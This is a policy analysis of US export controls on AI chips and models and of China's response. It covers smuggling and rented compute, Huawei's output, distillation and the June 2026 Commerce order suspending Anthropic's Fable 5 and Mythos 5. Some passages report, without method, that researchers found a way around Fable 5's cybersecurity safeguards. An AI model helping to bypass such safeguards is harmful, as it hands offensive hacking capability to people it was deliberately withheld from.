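Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher central estimate for smuggling alone, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used two methods. The first was to add up the chips alleged in indictments and press reports to have left legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjust the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second was to multiply the number of black-market vendors in China by the amount each was likely to sell. Most of the allegations are unproven, and almost nine-tenths of the documented amount comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker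 Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. The estimate also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10% to 80%.

ChinaTalk's lower figure and the higher estimate both draw on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, so they are not independent. Trade statistics provide a better check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

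Renting chips was legal in most cases until November 2026 and may have mattered more than smuggling. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they used remotely. This is more plausible than ChinaTalk's view that rented chips are probably not much use for large training runs because signals take too long to travel to and from China. During training, the chips exchange data mostly with each other inside the data centre, so this delay does little harm.

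Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers to say what share of theirs serves Chinese companies, and none would. The upper limit is high. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent commercially. Renting Nvidia chips was still legal for Chinese companies in August 2026, but by then BIS's enforcement arm was compiling a list of countries where they did so, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*.

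The controls have therefore let large numbers of chips through, and they were also slow to take effect. Nvidia sold China about 116,000 H800s, each equal to an H100 by this measure, before BIS restricted that chip in 2023.

### American approval and Chinese refusal

Since January 2026 Washington has been willing to license sales of the H200. By 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to congressional figures in the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military, were to get 75,000 and 150,000 of them. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, which exceeds ChinaTalk's estimate of China's entire chip stock. This is good evidence that Chinese companies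 want far more chips than they have, although sellers may ask for more than they expect to sell.

Few of the approved chips reached China at first. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement also covered Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

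Beijing was by then a large part of the reason. It began to admit H200s case by case in August, but required companies to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The allowance is thought to be up to 100,000 chips per company. Chinese officials do not want to depend more on American technology. They were prepared to let companies buy some H200s for training but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for running models, according to The Information, cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

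CNA reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If so, Beijing was holding back chips equal to about a fifth of ChinaTalk's total. But the 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of sales of the H200 and related licensed products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, but an eight-chip server had cost around $300,000 a year earlier. If Kessler was right in July, earlier sales cannot explain the difference. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these products to China but gave no reason.

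Prices on the mainland show how scarce the chips are. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for one with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Beijing could lower the H200 price by allowing imports, so American controls are no longer the only cause of that shortage. The controls explain the Blackwell price much better, because Washington does not license those chips for China.

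### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much larger, with Huawei's output equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range. The Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip of 2026, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

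Memory is currently the tightest limit on Chinese production of AI chips. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that supply it with data. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce HBM in quantity. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, about 240,000 would contain Chinese HBM, half would use a slower type of memory, and the rest would depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

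Huawei also depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits because of American controls. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until 2030. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon have enough capacity for Huawei's needs, but other chip designers also want that capacity. Cambricon, for instance, would need a larger share of SMIC's production to reach the target reported in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*. It would also have to find memory for those chips.

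Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, and Huawei plans one with 8,192. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive, but notes that the company has not published the measurements needed to judge how well such a large system works. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia's chips.

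These limits are the clearest sign that American policy is working as intended, because two of them, memory and manufacturing, result from legal restrictions on what China can buy.

### What a four-month lag means

Epoch AI also estimates how far behind the resulting models are, using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025. The gap between open and closed models is indirect evidence of how far behind China is, because Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai made the leading open models.

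For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the simulations Epoch AI uses to represent uncertainty, even if it is probably worse. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but their uncertainty ranges overlap. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

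Even six months may understate the gap. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although private testers may also have run the Chinese models through outside providers that degraded their performance. American companies also keep some of their strongest models out of public tests. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, suspects that Chinese developers do the same, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The article also reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on hacking tasks at six to seven months.

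Chinese models released after the period Epoch AI covered were stronger in absolute terms. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its business.

The length of China's lag behind the United States does not show whether the controls have worked. Even if the lag is short, the controls may have kept Chinese developers from drawing level or taking the lead. A long lag could have arisen without the controls, for example because American companies have more money.

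A follower also needs fewer chips than a leader. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was trained with less than a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-5. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only about 2 points lower. Training methods had improved in the meantime, and followers can use what the leaders have made public. This weakens the claim that fewer chips mean much later models. Controls could strongly affect who reaches the frontier first but have little effect on how soon others get there.

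Benchmarks also do not measure how many people can use a model. A developer needs a certain number of chips to train a model, and more for each additional user and task. A Chinese model four months behind might therefore be available to far fewer companies or government hackers at once. Searching for software flaws can also take many chips. Anthropic, for example, ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on one operating system. The tripling of server prices suggests that Chinese companies lack the capacity to run models at this scale, but nobody has published a good measure of that capacity.

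### Distillation

Chinese developers can also learn from American models by distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which may include worked solutions to mathematical problems or complete records of a programming task. The developer needs only an account, not the stronger model's weights, and it can spread its requests over many accounts to avoid attention.

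American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale, in breach of their terms of use. The US government has threatened sanctions, and the Chinese government rejects the accusations. Outsiders can't easily assess the evidence, because the American companies hold the records of the accounts and requests. A resemblance between two models' answers is weak evidence, because the internet contains a lot of text written by chatbots, and a developer may have trained on it without using the original model.

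Chip controls do not stop distillation, but they still affect it, because a developer needs chips to train on the stronger model's answers and more chips to serve the result. The developer also has to wait until the stronger model is available, so distillation can shorten a lag but is a poor way to take the lead. If much of China's progress came from distillation, the four-month figure would be less a measure of Chinese chips and more a measure of how freely American companies sell access. Withholding a model such as Mythos Preview from general sale makes it much harder to distill.

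### Do the controls buy time or build a competitor?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that even older chips are worth withholding. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented chip clusters mainly used chips of the H200's generation. When the US government was considering sales of the B30A, a newer Nvidia chip more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, IFP warned that the sales would give Chinese developers supercomputers as powerful as their American competitors' at a similar cost. The best evidence for this side is the size of the production gap and the unmet demand for 3.4 million chips.

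Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips do have to work with Huawei's, find the faults and help to fix them. Epoch AI, whose forecasts for Huawei are otherwise bleak, thinks this could considerably improve Huawei's software. The Trump administration accepts part of the argument. Kessler defended the H200 sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that no further restrictions on older chips were needed.

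Supporters of the controls can reply that Beijing wants self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, and point out that it kept out most of the H200s it was offered in 2026. Huang's side can answer that Beijing is wary of American chips because Washington has cut off the supply before. Both may be true, and the events of 2026 don't show how much each matters, because they came after four years of controls. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, however. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, which they can buy under the current rules, worth more than $35 billion at list price.

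The controls have two parts with different effects, though both sides tend to treat them as one policy. The ban on selling finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while the restrictions on memory and manufacturing machines limit how many chips they can make for those customers. Huang's argument is strong against the sales ban but weak against the restrictions on memory and machines, which for now seem to be the main limit on Chinese chip production. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's memory production grew far faster than analysts expect, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The controls probably hold China back until the end of the decade but leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Nobody knows how many months of AI progress that delay amounts to.

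The new rule on remote access may provide better evidence, because it restricts what was probably China's largest source of computing power. The bank Jefferies expects the new rules to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-centre revenue in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), though Nvidia says other customers will buy the chips. If BIS enforces the rule and chips matter as much as the rule's supporters believe, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year or two. If they stay four to six months behind after losing most of their rented chips, the case for the controls will be much weaker. Even this comparison could mislead, because China's Ministry of Commerce has promised unspecified countermeasures and Beijing could let in the H200s now in Hong Kong at any time.

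## How did the United States come to restrict the models themselves?

Chip controls limit what a rival can build, but they do not stop it from using an existing American model. BIS first addressed finished models in January 2025, when it required a licence to export their weights, but it never enforced the requirement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further by ordering Anthropic to withhold two models from every foreign person. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the public one, Fable 5, stayed off for almost three weeks.

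### The control on model weights

Besides limiting chips, the AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of advanced AI models to the Commerce Control List under a new entry, 4E091. The entry covered a model's weights if training the model, including any later fine-tuning, took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). BIS did not believe that any existing model met the criteria, but expected the most advanced ones to meet them soon.

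A company would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere abroad. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists 18 countries for which BIS would presume approval, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. BIS would presume denial for the rest. The requirement would also have applied to foreign developers who trained their models on chips covered by the EAR. For example, a French company that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in Paris would have needed American permission to send the weights to a data centre in Brazil.

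BIS exempted published weights, so the control did not cover most open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model. The scope of the control therefore depended on what open-weight developers, including Chinese ones, published. If one of them had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed American model trained with fewer would have become exempt.

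BIS never enforced the entry, and the November 2026 chip rule removed it along with the provision on weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight.

Even if BIS had enforced the control, it would not have affected ordinary use of a hosted model, because the customer never receives the weights. A developer would have needed a licence to put a copy of the model on a foreign server, but not to answer foreigners' questions from a server in Virginia.

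### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes the version he signed on 2 June as scaled back, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two versions nearly identical.

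Much of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns the defence of American computer systems. Trump told the Treasury and other agencies to work with industry to form a clearinghouse that would find and verify software flaws and coordinate patches. He also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

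For the models themselves, Trump gave agencies 60 days to set up a review that works as follows:

- The government runs classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask the government during development whether its model is likely to fall into that category.
- The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
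- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Developers can choose whether to take part. Under Section 3(c) of the order, the scheme cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order is voluntary in form but sets up a significant system for reviewing models before release, and calls it the administration's first direct involvement in such reviews. BGR considers a voluntary framework a workable start.

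The promise in Section 3(c) not to require licences applies only to what agencies do under the new scheme, and another clause preserves the powers they already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June and published a safety report on it and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two are the same underlying model (National Law Review, 2026). Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked certain cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was released to a much smaller group.

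Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive was an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a named item now needs an export licence. Commerce can send such a letter confidentially and without warning. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent it.

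The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or providing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg, which obtained a copy. The government had reportedly learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

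The order still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That evening Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to have the order set aside.

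On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Mondaq, 2026). Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 remained blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

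Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company had agreed to security commitments. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on releasing current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

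Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although an order Trump had signed four weeks earlier disclaimed any requirement for government approval. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence. The section applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

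Mondaq accepts that the models' publicly reported hacking abilities support a finding of risk under the military-intelligence provision. But Lutnick's order covered all foreign persons, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve even a Danish hospital. Mondaq calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter identified no military-intelligence use that the models enabled.

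Section 4817 seems a better fit for a worldwide order because it concerns the technology rather than particular users. But it applies only if the model counts as a technology. Lutnick's order covered only exports, reexports and transfers, so Commerce also had to treat a foreigner's use of the model as one of these.

### Is a hosted model an item?

The EAR apply to "items", meaning goods, software and technology. Technology is information required to develop, produce or use another item. A model's weights probably qualify as technology, and the Diffusion Rule treated them that way. Lutnick's letter instead named the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". According to Mondaq, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also didn't identify any item whose development, production or use required the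 models.

The government could probably establish a narrow version of this point, because an order covering a model presumably covers its weights. But that would not help the government much, because Anthropic's customers did not receive the weights.

Anthropic might also have claimed the EAR's exception for software that its maker has widely disseminated. Harvard Law Review considers this plausible, but it looks doubtful for a hosted model. Anthropic had given the public access to Fable 5 without distributing the software. To claim the exception, it would have to argue that access amounts to distribution, which would undercut its better argument that users receive no software at all.

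### Is answering a query an export?

A company exports an item when it sends or takes the item out of the United States, or when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. When a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model computes an answer on a server and the server sends it back. The weights, architecture and source code stay on the server.

BIS took the view in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a customer's remote use of software is not an export, provided that the supplier transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Mondaq published its analysis. In 2016 BIS also wrote that "potential access" to technology is not a release. The pending Remote Access Security Act also suggests that BIS lacked power over remote access.

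The government's best reply is that a model's abilities can be copied through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this with its models. If answers can transfer much of the technology, the government could argue that giving access to a model is equivalent to releasing the technology.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code and convert it into object code, which the machine runs. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the rule arguably should not cover access to a chatbot, even though distillation is possible. The comparison works best for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still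 be an export of software. For the user in Toronto, the stronger argument is that only an answer crosses the border.

However, Harvard Law Review discusses the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a model's answer could itself be technology. If a model wrote out information needed to develop a controlled item, sending that text abroad could be an export in the usual sense. But this would justify controls only on certain answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without saying which controlled items their answers might help to develop.

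Commerce's case on this point was therefore weak by BIS's earlier standards. In November, BIS was more cautious with rented chips and attached its licence requirement to the hardware.

Treasury sanctions, another legal route, also had a problem. They can cover services, and those on Russia already include some cloud services. But the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which authorizes them, bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers. Mondaq suggests that BIS could instead put models with specified technical features into 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list. All developers would then know what concerns the government, whereas the June letter went to only one.

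### Foreign employees

When a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the deemed export rule treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents.

A Canadian engineer on a work visa who handles the weights of Mythos 5 in San Francisco therefore probably receives controlled technology. If sending the weights to Canada requires a licence, her employer needs one before she can work with them. A Canadian colleague in sales who only types questions into the model learns no more about its workings than a customer does, so under BIS's earlier interpretation this is not a release. Lutnick's order covered both employees. The 2025 control on weights was milder and waived the licence for some deemed exports, according to Mondaq.

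Anthropic's customers had a similar problem with their own staff. National Law Review warned them that logins were only part of the problem, because company software may send requests to a restricted model automatically. A foreign contractor using an internal coding tool might have been using Fable 5 without knowing it. To comply with such an order, a company would have to know the nationality of everyone who used its tools and which model each tool called.

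### The government's case and Anthropic's

The Commerce Department declined to comment on its reasons in June, but the circumstances suggest a reasonable case for acting. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed only in their safeguards. If users could get around those safeguards, anyone with an account might have a tool that Anthropic had chosen to give only to a limited group. Agencies were still designing the voluntary review, whereas a letter could take effect the same day.

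Anthropic complied but called the order disproportionate. It did not think "a narrow potential jailbreak" (a way of bypassing safeguards) justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in saying so, because it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier and was last valued at more than $900 billion.

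The argument about the standard is still a good one, because no developer has perfect safeguards, as OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra showed. Whether Commerce overreacted in June depends mostly on how much of Mythos 5's hacking ability the bypass unlocked. If the bypass unlocked most of that ability, a suspension of a few weeks was a sensible precaution, but if it worked only for a few harmless tasks, Anthropic could have fixed it while the model stayed online.

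The order was poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal can use a bypass as easily as a foreign criminal can, but the order left Americans free to use Fable 5. It removed the risk at home only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. Commerce seems to have used export law because that was the power it had, rather than because the danger depended on users' nationality.

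### Voluntary arrangements after June

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time and showed it to the government beforehand. On 26 June, the company announced that it was releasing the model first to a few partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes these partners as vetted, and OpenAI told the government who they were. The company called the limited release a "short-term step" and expected to make the model more widely available within weeks.

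This was close to the procedure in Trump's order, although the agencies still had more than a month to design it. OpenAI formally had a choice, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight, so it is hard to know how freely it agreed.

The companies made broader promises on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI). The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

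In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body, issued a statement on incident reporting. The government can use such a statement to tell companies what it expects of them, but it would need a statute or regulation to legally require them to report incidents.

### What binds developers in December 2026

None of these federal measures requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model in the United States. The June order and the September accord are voluntary, and the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are no longer in force.

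Unlike its competitors, Anthropic made specific commitments in exchange for the lifting of the controls. If it breaks them, Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement, on Commerce's reading of the law. Other developers know they could receive a similar letter. The courts may never decide whether the June letter was lawful, because Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued. BIS has also added to its powers of this kind. According to WilmerHale, the November chip rule includes a new is-informed provision that lets BIS tell individual companies they need a licence to send specified items to certain persons or destinations.

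Since 19 November, no entry on the control list has specifically covered model weights. If weights count as technology, the general rules on embargoed countries and military users still apply to them. Sending weights abroad is the clearest case of exporting a model, and nobody can reverse it, yet BIS has repealed the only control written for it. The government has instead claimed power over hosted access, where its legal case is much weaker and the developer can cut off a user at any time.

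State laws impose firmer duties. New York and California have both passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026). California's main law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Federal action could still weaken both. In June, members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft that would temporarily override some state AI laws, and the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

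## How has China responded to models it cannot use?

A U.S. order in June cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a few weeks. People in China had no official access to any Claude model before the order or after the Commerce Department lifted it. Chinese companies have since built their own security tools and published the weights of strong general-purpose models. An unusual Chinese law also requires software and hardware makers to report new flaws to the government within two days. Western researchers worry that the state's hackers learn of flaws found by Chinese AI tools through this reporting.

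### Closed from both sides

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. Since September 2025, its terms have also excluded any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China, even if it operates elsewhere, as a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company might. OpenAI does not include China on its list of supported countries either, and in July 2024 it began blocking Chinese developers who had been connecting to its models anyway. Both companies chose to impose these restrictions, which the EAR did not generally require.

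Chinese law would keep most American chatbots off the market in any case. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow the state's content rules. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator can have noncompliant foreign services blocked.

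But the Chinese rules do not cover a company that uses a model only in-house. A Chinese bank would probably not break them by running Mythos on its own code, so Chinese security teams lack Mythos because Anthropic refuses to supply it.

Some people in China use unofficial accounts to get around their exclusion from ordinary Claude models. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese commentary, reports that programmers in China are fans of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, even though some people call Claude "anti-China AI" because of the views of Anthropic's chief executive on the country. Unofficial accounts are little help in getting access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to organisations it had chosen.

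### What officials, scholars and the Chinese press made of Mythos

Reports of what Chinese officials think about Mythos rely on unnamed sources. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report that officials feared the United States could turn the model into an offensive weapon, and that they resented being denied it even for ordinary use. Before President Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States in September, they were reportedly drafting countermeasures in case Washington acted first, such as sanctions on American AI companies. These would have little effect on Anthropic, which does no business in China. The Ministry of Commerce publicly threatened "all necessary measures", but in response to Bessent's talk of sanctions over stolen intellectual property, not to the release of Mythos.

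Scholars at Chinese state institutions have responded under their own names. Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that Western analysts link to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), Li describes Anthropic's selection of trusted users as "an exclusive AI club" that shuts most countries out. Li concludes that China needs AI it can control itself, and that it should offer the world a better model of AI governance than America's, where a few companies decide how to use the technology. The article also calls for multilateral cooperation, which implies that the exclusion could end, even though Li's case for self-reliance assumes that it will last.

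Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, puts more weight on cooperation. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao calls AI safety one of the few areas where the two countries can still work together. Xiao's earlier article, *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026), discusses a congressional report that accuses China of buying or stealing its way to advanced AI. Xiao observes that such beliefs shape American policy whether or not they are fully substantiated. Neither Li nor Xiao speaks for the government.

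Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos was finding flaws. In ChinaTalk's collection, China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC argue that Glasswing's members could learn of the flaws and fix their systems early, while Chinese companies had to search for the flaws themselves and stayed exposed for longer. The argument is less convincing for shared software such as Linux once a patch is out, because Chinese companies can install it too.

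An anonymous Chinese security researcher told the consumer technology outlet X.PIN that Mythos mattered mainly because it lowered the skill needed for an attack. The researcher did not expect Mythos to empty anyone's Alipay account yet. The researcher also thought it was sensible to let large companies check their own systems first.

Other writers focused on money. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic announcing that evil organisations would soon have the same abilities and inviting upright companies to pay for protection. "Collecting protection money makes money too", it wrote. It also warned that Chinese developers would be unable to study or distill the best American models if companies stopped selling them to the public. The technology account Cyber Zen Heart thought Anthropic's caution was genuine but also helped it charge high prices.

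Few of these writers doubted that Mythos could do what Anthropic said. ChinaTalk describes the general mood as slightly grudging respect. Some commentators had an incentive to accept the claims, since fear of an American model helps justify spending more on Chinese AI and security products.

### Qihoo 360's answer to Mythos

The company that has pressed this argument hardest is Qihoo 360, one of China's largest cybersecurity firms. Its claims came in two rounds.

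In the weeks around the Mythos announcement in April, the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360 said that a system of cooperating AI agents had found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws. More than 50 were high-severity flaws in products such as Windows, Microsoft Office and Android, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. The company had also won the Tianfu Cup, a major Chinese hacking contest, and said the system helped find about half of the flaws it found there. It also said that an agent took only minutes to find a critical Office flaw that had gone unnoticed for about eight years.

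Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, analysed these announcements in April. He judged that 360's system was significant but did not yet appear to match the reasoning Anthropic had described in Mythos. He thought it was closer to Big Sleep, a Google system that speeds up separate stages of the search for flaws but does not carry out the whole task by itself. 360's examples included a Windows kernel flaw that the company claimed to have found but that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea.

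Benincasa told Bloomberg, in an article carried by Insurance Journal (2026), that even if 360 had overstated some of its results, AI was becoming "something closer to a scalable engine for vulnerability research". The company did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

The second round came in June, when 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented two products at a conference in Beijing. Tulong Feng searches for flaws, and Yitian Zhen automates defence and responses to intrusions. Zhou called Tulong Feng the "Chinese Mythos" and said it had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* (2026).

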